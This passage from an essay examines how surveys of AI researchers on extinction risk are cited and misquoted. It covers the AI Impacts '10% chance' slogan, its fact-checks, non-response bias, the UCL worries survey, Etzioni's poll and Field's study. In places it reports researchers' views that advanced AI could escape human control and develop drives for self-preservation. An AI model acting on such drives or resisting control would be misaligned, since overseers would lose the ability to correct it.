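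An appendix to the preprint reports a larger gap between the groups, with 71% of those who had thought more giving an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. But another table in the same appendix puts the median for both groups at 5%, and if 71% of one group had answered above 10%, that group's median would be above 10% too. An advocate could correctly attribute the 71% to the preprint, but the figure is almost certainly wrong and nobody should cite it.

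AI researchers are probably harder to sway than the public, as Grace and colleagues suggest. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants. Most of the specialists already had considered views, and the superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts, even with incentives to share their best arguments.

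People who resist an argument might still give a different estimate when the answer format changes, and even a much weaker effect would matter. If a new format lowered AI researchers' estimates by a factor of 600 instead of 600,000, a median of 5% would become about 1 in 12,000. No one has run this test on AI researchers, so neither side can say how much of the 5% depends on asking for a percentage.

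Two studies from 2026 reused the first AI Impacts question, but they don't fill this gap. Kauk put it to language models, whose answers don't show how researchers would respond to a "1-in-X" format. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* explains that the organisers of the Harvard event added a parenthetical containing the word "unimpeded". Too much else differed from the original survey for the result to show the effect of the new wording.

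### Which wording to trust

Random assignment can show that a wording changed the answers, but not which answer is closer to what people believe, let alone to the truth. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction against a record of past extinctions. Some respondents may not have had a number in mind before they were asked, and no wording could reveal an estimate they didn't have.

Wording effects therefore give some support to the argument in the title of the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An opponent who accepts that argument should also apply it to reassuring figures. Using the "1-in-X" test to dismiss the researchers' 5% while relying on the superforecasters' 0.38% would be inconsistent, since the 0.38% is also a percentage and nobody has retested it in the "1-in-X" format.

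An advocate could accept the "1-in-X" test's evidence that estimates are unreliable and still call for regulation as a precaution. Avital Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes an argument by some supporters of the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when a possible harm is severe but uncertain. They argue that if forecasters can't tell a 0.001% risk from a 0.000001% risk, society should treat the smaller risk as if it were the larger one.

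Morris explains that people usually ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. Merely asking about extinction would therefore make the estimates too high. The institute planned to test whether skilled forecasters contradict themselves when they estimate tiny probabilities, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where researchers know the right answer. It also proposed asking whether a disaster is more or less likely than a familiar event, such as being struck by lightning. Respondents wouldn't have to produce a number, but the choice of familiar event might influence their answers, as the list of examples seems to have done.

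## The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction

A claim spread widely in 2023 that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. It comes from the loss-of-control question in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. Of the 162 people who answered that question, 81 gave a probability of 10% or more.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports the question's median answer, 10%, but not the count of 81. Readers could infer "half" from the median alone, so the claim was true of the people who answered. The problem was that advocates of regulation repeated it without saying who had answered or what they had been asked.

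### From questionnaire to slogan

As in 2023, the question covered both extinction and severe disempowerment. Another 149 people answered the broader version, about any AI cause, with a median of 5%. The results page lists the two medians one after the other.

The figure reached a large audience through *The A.I. Dilemma* (Harris and Raskin, 2023), a talk dated 9 March 2023. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, and are known for the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. They told their audience that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that "humans go extinct from our inability to control AI", then repeated the claim for emphasis. They kept the cause, an inability to control AI, but left out disempowerment, the number of respondents and the 5% median.

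The figure also had little to do with most of the talk. A few minutes after citing it, the speakers said they were not there to discuss an "AGI apocalypse", in which AI becomes smarter than people and escapes their control, although they called it a real concern. They went on to discuss voice cloning, fraud and surveillance, which the survey question did not cover.

NBC Nightly News described the survey more carefully that month. In *Transcript*, a LessWrong post, WilliamKiely (2023) records the presenter Lester Holt telling viewers that nearly half of the researchers in a survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Holt was evidently citing the question that AI Impacts had asked everyone in the survey, to which 48% of 559 people answered 10% or more. When Holt asked Raskin for his own view, Raskin said he didn't know.

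Harris and Raskin then wrote *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (2023) for the New York Times with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The essay put disempowerment back into the claim and attributed the view to half of "those surveyed", but it described the group as "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". AI Impacts had contacted about 4,271 people, of whom 738 responded to some part of the survey and 162 answered this question. It chose them because they had published at one of two conferences, not because they were top academics or worked at leading companies.

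The essay also left out loss of control and gave the cause simply as "future A.I. systems". It therefore paired the answer to the narrower question with wording closer to that of the broader one. The median answer to the broader question was 5%, so fewer than half of the people who answered it can have given 10% or more.

A month later, the physicist Max Tegmark made the claim twice in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023), published in Time. He first wrote that half of AI researchers put the chance of AI driving humanity extinct at 10% or more, and later that half of "all" AI researchers do. Both sentences linked to the survey but omitted all of the original qualifications.

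| Version | Loss of control named | Disempowerment included | Limited to respondents | Number of people | 5% median given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The A.I. Dilemma*, 9 March 2023 | Yes | No | No | Not given | No |
| New York Times, 24 March 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | "Over 700" | No |
| Time, 25 April 2023 | No | No | No | Not given | No |

Other outlets repeated these versions. Futurism quoted Tegmark's sentence, and BroBible's headline, *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*, left out the 10%. Read literally, the headline probably understates the result. Only 25% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, so about three-quarters thought one at least possible. But many readers will have taken "could" to mean that half the field expects extinction.

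Leaving out disempowerment is a misquotation because it makes the outcome worse than the one in the question. It is also selective to omit the 5% median, which was on the same page and would have changed many readers' impression. A writer could easily have avoided both faults by saying that half of 162 researchers saw at least a 10% chance that losing control of AI would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment, while the median on a broader question was 5%.

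The speakers used the question with the higher median, but they could have made the risk sound worse by citing its mean, which was about 20%, or one in five. So none of this shows that they were looking for the most frightening number.

### The fact-checks

By early May 2023, at least three critics had challenged the claim. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell published a fact-check and was not convinced by the survey. The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt went through the anonymised answers and called the claim false in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. Sundin (2023), in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, called it a "factoid", meaning a false claim that people believe.

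Mitchell pointed out that only 81 people had given 10% or more. Weiss-Blatt added that some of them were students, and that it was a stretch to present them as half of a field with hundreds of thousands of researchers. But a random sample of 162 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points whether it is drawn from 4,000 people or 400,000. If the respondents were typical of the researchers AI Impacts contacted, between 42% and 58% of that group would probably have given 10% or more.

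In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked a new random group the same question, and 51% of 661 people gave a probability of at least 10%. That result removes most of the objection about sample size. Both surveys could still share a bias, and neither covers researchers who don't publish at the venues AI Impacts chose. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that even the wider 2023 survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

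Sundin's best-known objection is that the question had a response rate of 4%. He divided the 162 answers by the 4,271 people AI Impacts contacted. This calculation treats everyone who never saw the question as having refused to answer it.

AI Impacts' results page confirms that only random subsets of participants received one of the two extinction questions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that more than 90% of the people who saw each question answered it, so no more than about 180 people can have seen the loss-of-control question. Sundin makes the same mistake again when he calculates that 22% of the survey's respondents answered this question and calls that low, because most respondents never saw it.

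Sundin's method would halve a survey's response rate if the survey split its respondents between two questions, even if the people answering each were just as representative. A fairer estimate starts from the 536 people who finished the 2022 survey, or 12.5% of those contacted. If the extinction questions came near the end, as one did in 2023, and at least 90% of those who saw them answered, the response rate was about 11% to 12.5%. That is low enough to worry about, but about three times Sundin's figure.

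Sundin also correctly notes that the essay's "over 700" is wrong, that the respondents were conference authors and that advocates had picked the question on which the estimated risk was twice as high. But he is selective too in reporting the question that 559 people answered. He gives the medians, the means and the shares who put at least a 50% chance on an extremely good outcome (20%) or an extremely bad one (9%). He does not mention that 48% put at least a 10% chance on the extremely bad outcome, which AI Impacts reports in its summary.

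Weiss-Blatt's article also leaves out the 48% figure. Readers of either fact-check needed that figure most, because it comes from more than three times as many answers and nearly matches the "half" in dispute. It would have made the claim harder to dismiss as the opinion of 81 people. It still would not have justified the wording in Time, because "extremely bad" need not mean extinction and the question assumed that machines would one day outperform people at everything.

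The headline of Sundin's article is also too strong, because the sample can't show whether or not half of AI researchers hold this view.

Weiss-Blatt also objected that the survey had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, which she said was no coincidence. That objection no longer applies, because the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the 2022 and 2023 results together in October 2025. She also criticized AI Impacts' funding. Its fiscal sponsor was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of the best-known people warning of extinction, and much of AI Impacts' other funding came from groups concerned about the same risk.

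In AI Impacts' October 2025 FAQ, Katja Grace replies that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the survey's funding went to respondents. Funders' interests may well affect which questions a survey includes, and a team with other concerns might never have asked about extinction. But those interests are a weaker explanation for the answers, because the funders did not select the researchers who responded.

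Weiss-Blatt asked both the New York Times and Time for corrections. The request was reasonable, but calling the whole claim false was not. The essay in the Times had the wrong number of people, Tegmark's essay in Time had the wrong outcome, and a one-sentence correction could have fixed either error.

### The people who did not answer

Low response rates are a more serious problem than small samples, because collecting more answers doesn't remove the bias if the people who respond have different opinions from those who don't. AI Impacts heard from 17% of the researchers it contacted in 2022 and 15% in 2023.

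On the 2023 loss-of-control question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, but 85% of the researchers invited did not respond. The true share would be 8% if all of them would have answered below 10%, and 93% if all of them would have answered 10% or more. Neither extreme is plausible, so the dispute is about who did not respond and why.

Some sceptics stayed away because of the questions. Thomas Dietterich, the former association president who declined to take part in 2023, told Scientific American that, as in previous years, many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many people opened the survey, disliked the questions and left, the survey's probability estimates would be too high.

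This could have had only a limited effect on the 2023 result. According to Grace and colleagues, 492 people opened the survey without answering anything, compared with 2,778 who answered at least one question. Even if all 492 would have given less than 10%, the share giving at least 10% would fall only from 51% to about 43%. They also probably didn't all leave because the survey mentioned extinction. Grace explains that people could see only three pages before they had to answer something, and only the third page mentioned it.

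Most people who didn't respond never opened the survey. The invitation was vague, so few of them can have known that the survey would ask about extinction. Some may have recognised the organisation. In 2022, Grace tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and saw no systematic effect on response rates. Grace describes this as an informal trial, so it could have missed a small effect.

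In 2024, AI Impacts sent people a link to explain why if they didn't want to take part. Tens of thousands received it, but only twelve replied, two of whom said they wanted to prevent harm they expected from such research. Grace suggests that opinion might account for about 10% of non-responses, but doubts the share is that high. If it were, and all of those people would have answered below 10% while the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the 51% would fall to about 47%, which is slightly less than half but doesn't change the general picture.

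Other reasons for not responding could also have affected the results. Margaret Mitchell ignored her invitation, as she generally does when strangers email to ask for more work, and suspects that junior people are more likely to reply. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of those contacted. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate probably made the results less alarming.

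Grace's main argument in 2025 is that an influx of worried researchers can't have produced the survey's median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. Respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were worried about AI.

This is a good defence of the 5% median but a weaker defence of the slogan, which depends on how many people gave 10% or more. That share can change a lot while the median stays the same. The comparison also combines all three versions of the extinction question, so it doesn't isolate loss of control. And it doesn't account for sceptics like Dietterich, who may be missing from the survey because they have thought a great deal about AI.

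Grace's reply to the criticism that people dropped out partway is also stronger for the 2023 survey than for the 2022 one. In 2023, 95% of respondents reached the end. In 2022, when 162 people answered the question behind the slogan, only 73% did. If everyone who left early would have answered below 10%, the share at 10% or above would fall from 50% to about 36%. That assumption is extreme, but the calculation shows that the 2022 figure was less secure than the 2023 one.

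Some outside evidence suggests that the survey's estimates might be high. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2022, and about 20% took part. The respondents' median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022. The wording differed slightly, so the gap may have nothing to do with non-response. Advocates who treat the AI Impacts results as settled should still mention the lower estimate, and opponents who cite it should disclose that its response rate was not much better.

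Grace argues that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but based on it she expected about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by another team had a response rate of 4%. These comparisons show that AI Impacts did reasonably well at getting responses, but a sample can still be biased when the response rate is typical.

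The wording "half of respondents" avoids most of this dispute because it makes clear that the figure describes the people who answered. Adding the response rate would let readers judge how far to generalise.

### Boarding the aeroplane

Harris and Raskin followed their figure with a comparison that became almost as well known. They asked the audience to imagine that half of the engineers who built a plane saw a 10% chance that everyone on it would die. Raskin repeated the comparison on NBC, and the New York Times essay opened with it.

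The comparison is sound in one respect, because a risk can be unacceptable even when experts disagree about its size. If half of the engineers put the chance of a crash at 10% and the other half put it at zero, the average would still be 5%, and hardly anyone would board the plane.

The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023) objected the day after the essay appeared, calling the comparison "wildly misleading" because flight safety is based on well-understood physics and a lot of data, while estimates of an AI apocalypse are "just made-up numbers". He also argued that AI experts benefit when people think AI is powerful, whereas airlines gain nothing by telling passengers that flying is dangerous.

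The point about evidence is right, and it identifies the comparison's main weakness. People trust an engineer's estimate because engineers have seen planes fly and crash. The comparison encourages the same trust in forecasts that nobody can check. But weak evidence of danger doesn't show that AI is safe, and passengers would find little reassurance in hearing that the engineers had no idea how likely a crash was. Giansiracusa agreed with much of the essay's proposals, including safety checks like those for new medicines.

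The argument about incentives is less convincing for this survey. People who sell AI may gain from making it sound powerful, but many respondents were academics. Grace found in 2023 that the median estimate was at least 5% among both university and industry researchers.

Sundin objected in 2023 that nobody knew how to build superintelligent AI, so asking researchers about its dangers was like asking the Wright brothers about the risks of a jumbo jet. AI has advanced a great deal since then, which weakens the analogy. Even in 2023, it was a better argument against trusting the number than against caution, because researchers who could not estimate the danger could not rule it out either.

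The comparison has other faults that its critics did not mention. A plane crashes during a particular flight, but the survey question had no deadline. The respondents were authors from across machine learning, many of whom had probably never worked on the most advanced systems, so "the engineers who built it" overstates their knowledge. The passengers also seem able to get the same benefits from another flight. In the same survey, the mean probability of an extremely good outcome was 24%, against 14% for an extremely bad one. A fair comparison would include AI's possible benefits, even though they may not justify the risk.

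Tegmark instead asked how people would react if half of all astronomers gave an asteroid at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. An asteroid is a better comparison for a threat to everyone, because people can choose not to board a plane. But astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, so the comparison gives the survey even more scientific authority than the plane does.

### The claim in 2025 and 2026

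The original sentences are still online. The podcast page for the talk, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), lists the claim first among its "major takeaways", and still included it in March 2026. Time's version of Tegmark's essay, last modified in August 2026, still makes the claim twice. AI Impacts includes the New York Times essay in the list of notable citations on its results page without pointing out the essay's mistakes.

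Newer writing tends to be more careful. The 2025 treaty proposal on superintelligence cites the 2023 survey's finding that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of extinction, and other recent papers report the share as a range from 38% to 51%. Both versions include the words "at least" and are based on far more answers than the claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance.

The 2022 survey is still cited, though. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that 48% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". This is much better than the slogan because it attributes the view to respondents, quotes the outcome correctly and uses the question that AI Impacts asked all of them.

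It still contains small mistakes. It gives the sample as 738, although 559 people answered this question, and it calls the respondents conference attendees, although AI Impacts had contacted authors. Weiss-Blatt's article also contains the second mistake, so that mistake doesn't favour either side.

The choice of year matters more. When the book came out, the 2023 results had been public for more than a year and a half. Almost five times as many researchers had answered the same question in that survey, and 38% of them put the chance at 10% or higher. Citing only the older, higher figure is selective, because readers would probably think researchers were less worried if they knew the share had since fallen by ten percentage points. A writer could defend using the 2022 figure by arguing that the two samples aren't comparable, but the supplement doesn't include that argument.

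According to a note on the same page of the supplement, even a 5% chance of killing everyone would more than justify shutting down the whole field of AI. By that reasoning, the newer 38%, or even the 5% median, would have supported the supplement's case for alarm just as well.

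## Surveys that ask about worries and agreement

Some surveys of AI researchers ask what worries them, or whether they agree with a statement, instead of asking for probabilities. The results show the share who gave each answer. If 3% of researchers name a danger, those researchers may put its probability above or below 3%, and the other 97% may still give it some chance. But because the share is also a percentage, a writer can easily set it beside AI Impacts' 5% median as if both measured the chance of a catastrophe.

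### One worry each

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 randomly chosen people who had posted papers in AI-related categories of the preprint site arXiv since 2020. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 of the completed surveys. The group surveyed is broader than the one AI Impacts contacts, because it includes scientists in other fields who use AI tools and social scientists who study AI. Three-quarters of the respondents said their job mostly involved AI, and 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

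The 4,260 make up 4.3% of those invited. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6% because it counts all 7,595 people who started the survey, though only 5,318 finished. Counting everyone who opened AI Impacts' 2023 survey would raise its rate from 15% to about 18%. An opponent of regulation who dismisses the AI Impacts results for their low response rate therefore has even less reason to rely on UCL's. The UCL team paid nobody to take part and accepts that its respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

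When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3,718 people typed an answer. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Existential risk was mentioned by 3.4%, or about 125 people.

With so many categories, a low share was normal. Existential risk ranked only sixteenth, but privacy, which made the top ten, had just 4.0%. The team also put several related fears in separate categories:

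| Category | Share of answers | What the category covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under human control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | The development of superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

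AI Impacts asked about extinction and disempowerment together and asked some people specifically about loss of control, so its questions overlap with at least three of these rows. Existential risk, alignment and disempowerment add up to 8.4%, though the true share is probably a little lower because some answers may have counted more than once. A single category of that size would have ranked fourth. The paper combines other categories, and reports that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. That grouping is reasonable, but a similar one for fears about losing control could have more than doubled the 3%.

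Some people who fear a catastrophe may also be in the malicious-use category. A researcher whose greatest worry is that terrorists will use AI to design a virus would probably belong there, but the same fear would count towards extinction under AI Impacts' general question. Karanam, the team's main coder, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of those who mentioned misuse described a specific case, so there is no way to tell how many had a disaster in mind and how many were thinking of lesser misuse, such as students cheating on essays.

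### How 3% and 5% can both be right

Suppose someone asks the ten imaginary panellists, whose median was 5%, for their greatest worry about AI. If the person who said 70% names extinction and everyone else names misinformation or jobs, the share naming extinction is 10%. If that person names something else instead, the share is zero, but the median probability is still 5%.

The UCL survey shows that people's greatest worry is a poor guide to their other worries. In a separate question, a large majority of respondents worried that AI would harm some members of the public more than others, yet only 3.8% named inequality as their greatest worry. When respondents could choose several harms from a list, using data without consent was among their top three choices, but privacy made up only 4.0% of the typed answers. Similarly, more than half of respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey thought that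 AI's effect on misinformation deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, while 8.8% of UCL's respondents named misinformation as their greatest worry.

A sceptic could reply that extinction is a special case. A 5% chance of everyone dying amounts to about 400 million expected deaths, so anyone who really believed in it should worry about it more than misinformation. On this view, the UCL answers suggest that researchers give 5% when asked for a number in a survey but don't take it very seriously.

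This is plausible, and it fits the evidence that some people have no settled estimate until someone asks for one. But people seldom rank their worries by multiplying deaths by probabilities. They often name what is already happening or what they see in their own work, whereas AI Impacts' main questions about catastrophe had no deadline. The two surveys also reached different people in different years. Asking the same researchers both questions could show how many of those who give extinction a 5% or 20% chance would name it as their greatest worry.

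The 3% figure counts against one claim that advocates of regulation might want to make, that extinction is AI researchers' main concern. In UCL's sample it clearly wasn't, even with alignment and disempowerment included.

### From "most worried" to "not concerned"

The team did not include the 3% figure in the 13 findings it listed when it published its first report, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (March 2025). The omission was probably innocent, since Karanam describes spending a summer reading the typed answers. Karanam's article came out the month after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and opens with the book's title. Its headline is a question about whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat of AI, followed by the answer "Our survey suggests not".

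That answer goes further than the question allows. By the same reasoning, AI researchers wouldn't be concerned about privacy or inequality, but the survey's other results show that they are. The body of the article is more careful, reporting that 3% were "most worried" about existential risk and adding that this "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment. The article ends by calling the respondents "the people building it". This is also too strong, because most of them work in universities and some only use or study AI.

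The headline of Intelligibberish's blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) drops the word "most", which makes the other 97% seem not to worry at all. The headline would suit an opponent of regulation, but the post argues for more concern about AI. It says that most researchers "haven't studied the question", so their lack of worry is not evidence that the risk is low.

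O'Donovan and colleagues say in their abstract that only 3% of researchers "prioritise" existential risks, which is fair. They then urge policymakers to work on harms that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". The survey supports this advice only if researchers' worries are a good guide to which risks matter. Yet the same paper criticises AI Impacts for treating researchers as experts with privileged access to the future, and Karanam says the value of the answers isn't in their predictive power. If researchers can't judge how likely extinction is, the fact that few of them name it first is weak evidence that policymakers can set it aside. In a footnote, the paper does direct readers to AI Impacts' reply to its critics.

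Two-thirds of the respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects, and only a quarter thought companies should be free to train their models on any public text or images. According to Tech Brew (2025), about four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% were in favour. The same article reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and only 9% saw more risks than benefits. An opponent of regulation who cited the 3% and the 54% as evidence that researchers see no need for rules would be omitting the answers most relevant to that claim.

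Tech Brew adds that the survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. By December 2026, the answers were nearly two and a half years old, so the 3% is a poor guide to what researchers worry about now.

### Etzioni's poll about dates

An earlier dispute shows the problem with using a survey about one subject as evidence about another. In September 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published an article in MIT Technology Review headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He objected to the influence of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had warned of the danger, and to Bostrom's reliance on surveys of researchers. He then presented his own poll.

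The poll went to fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an honour for established researchers, and asked when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 responses, a response rate of 41%:

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
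| Never | 25% | 20 |

An opponent of regulation could write that 92.5% of these experts did not expect superintelligence within 25 years. An advocate could use the same table to write that three-quarters expected it to arrive eventually. Neither figure measures how dangerous the experts thought it would be. Someone who expects superintelligence in 15 years may think it less dangerous than someone who expects it in 50.

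The format also hid uncertainty about the date. A respondent who put the chance of superintelligence within 25 years at 40% could reasonably have chosen "more than 25 years" as the most likely answer, and would look the same in the table as someone who thought an earlier arrival was impossible.

Allan Dafoe, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had complained about Bostrom's use of surveys and then used a survey to refute him, and argued that *Superintelligence* owed its impact to its explanation of the danger, which Etzioni had not addressed. According to FHI, they criticised both the poll's design and Etzioni's interpretation of it, and a more detailed analysis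 found that its results were similar to those of a survey Bostrom and Vincent Müller had published in 2014. FHI was hardly neutral, since Bostrom led it, but Etzioni responded constructively and apologised, and the magazine added his response to the end of the article.

If the two surveys' results were similar, most of the disagreement came from the headlines and arguments built on them. The correction spread less widely than the original claim. In August 2017, AI Ethics' *The fearless side of the great debate* (2017) still cited Etzioni's article to support the statement that most mainstream AI researchers think the doomsday fears are unfounded. By November 2019, the article had a softer headline, "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think", but this was still a claim about danger, while the poll covered only dates.

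Advocates can make the same mistake when they treat a forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon as evidence that it will be disastrous. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer, but their mean estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome fell. A nearer date may still make rules more urgent for someone who already believes in the danger.

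### A catastrophe that is "plausible"

Advocates also cite a survey that did not measure probability. In 2022, researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, responded to it by agreeing or disagreeing with a list of statements. Of those surveyed, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

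"Plausible" has no agreed numerical meaning. One researcher might call a 1% chance of such a disaster plausible while another might reserve the word for chances of at least 20%, so two people with identical estimates could give opposite answers. The 36% is in effect the share of respondents whose estimates met a threshold that each person chose and did not report. It is close to the 38% of AI Impacts' respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, but this doesn't mean the two surveys confirm each other.

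The outcomes also differ, since a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people and leave billions alive. Agreement with the statement therefore isn't a forecast of extinction. But the statement is narrower than AI Impacts' general question in one respect, because it concerns decisions made by AI and seems to exclude cases where people use AI as a weapon.

Improve the News' *Survey* reported the result under a headline in which 36% of researchers "fear" a nuclear-level catastrophe. A person can find an event plausible without fearing it much, as most airline passengers do with a crash. The article sets out opposing views of the news, and its case for a pause goes further than the headline. It describes a third of researchers as "warning" of a major catastrophe, although they had only answered a survey question, and says nearly three-quarters think AI could "soon" bring revolutionary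 change. The case against a pause, which doesn't dispute the 36%, is that AI could help with problems such as inequality and climate change, and that holding it back would solve nothing.

An opponent could fairly say that nearly two-thirds of language researchers did not agree that such a catastrophe was plausible, which would be a useful correction to the headline. It would be misleading to add that these researchers put the risk at zero, because someone who gave it a 2% chance might well have declined to call it plausible.

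The article also reports that only 41% of researchers thought AI should be regulated. An advocate who quotes the 36% in support of new rules should mention this figure too, since it comes from the same report and most readers would probably assume that people who fear a nuclear-scale disaster work in a field where most people want regulation.

### What researchers ought to worry about

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in AI, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of those invited had published at the NeurIPS conference. The sample also included safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study, who were probably more worried than most.

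The abstract reports that 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", though the results section gives 77%. Safety researchers made up only 9% of respondents, so they don't explain the high figure. Even if all of them agreed, leaving them out would lower the 77% to about 75%.

But the statement is about what researchers ought to do. A civil engineer can believe that engineers should be concerned about bridges collapsing and also that a particular bridge is almost certainly safe. In the same survey, 43% agreed that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Since 77% agreed with the first statement, at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both. An advocate who quotes only the first and an opponent who quotes only the second would be counting some of the same people as allies.

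The other well-known result concerns instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Many arguments for extinction risk depend on it. According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts "had heard of" the term, and Intelligibberish repeats this about AI researchers in general. In the detailed results, however, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who must have known a little about it. So at least 37% had heard of the term, and more if anyone in the 63% had.

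Field found that people who knew less about AI safety concepts tended to be less concerned, and suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Advocates can use this to argue that low estimates from AI researchers are often uninformed. For example, 41% of those less familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people) agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 15% of those who knew the concept. But the group who knew it can't have had more than about 26 people, so that 15% represents at most about four.

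An opponent can reply that worry may come first and lead people to the literature. The concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic can call *them* the uninformed ones. The effect is too small to give either reading much support. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

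Two other results weaken the idea that sceptics simply lack information. Field gave respondents a short passage to read, in some cases a warning about advanced AI by Stuart Russell or another writer, and their opinions barely changed. A few paragraphs may be too little to change anyone's mind, but one would expect a larger effect if ignorance were the main reason for their scepticism. In addition, 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. That is close to the central claim of instrumental convergence, so many researchers seem to accept the idea without knowing its name.

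### A majority for slowing down

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This result is in some ways more useful to an advocate of regulation than a p(doom), because it concerns what should happen, but it doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is. Someone might favour slowing down because of unemployment, cyberattacks or energy use, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might oppose it because they expect a rival country to continue.

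The headline makes it easy to connect the majority with catastrophic risk. Neither the headline nor the summary beneath it gives the number of researchers or the wording of the question, and many people who share an article read no further. "Slowing or stopping" also combines two very different policies. The summary would be accurate if 50% wanted development to slow a little and 5% wanted it to end, or if those numbers were reversed.

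The options a survey offers could easily create or remove such a majority. Field asked when people should build artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Respondents could choose "never", "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible" or "as fast as possible". An advocate of regulation could count "soon, but not as fast as possible" as support for slowing down, while an opponent could count it as support for going ahead.

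## Superforecasters, specialists and self-selected groups

Changing who answers a question can change the estimate as much as changing the question itself. The XPT, the tournament that produced the superforecasters' 0.38%, is a clear example because superforecasters and specialists answered the same questions in the same months.

### How the tournament worked

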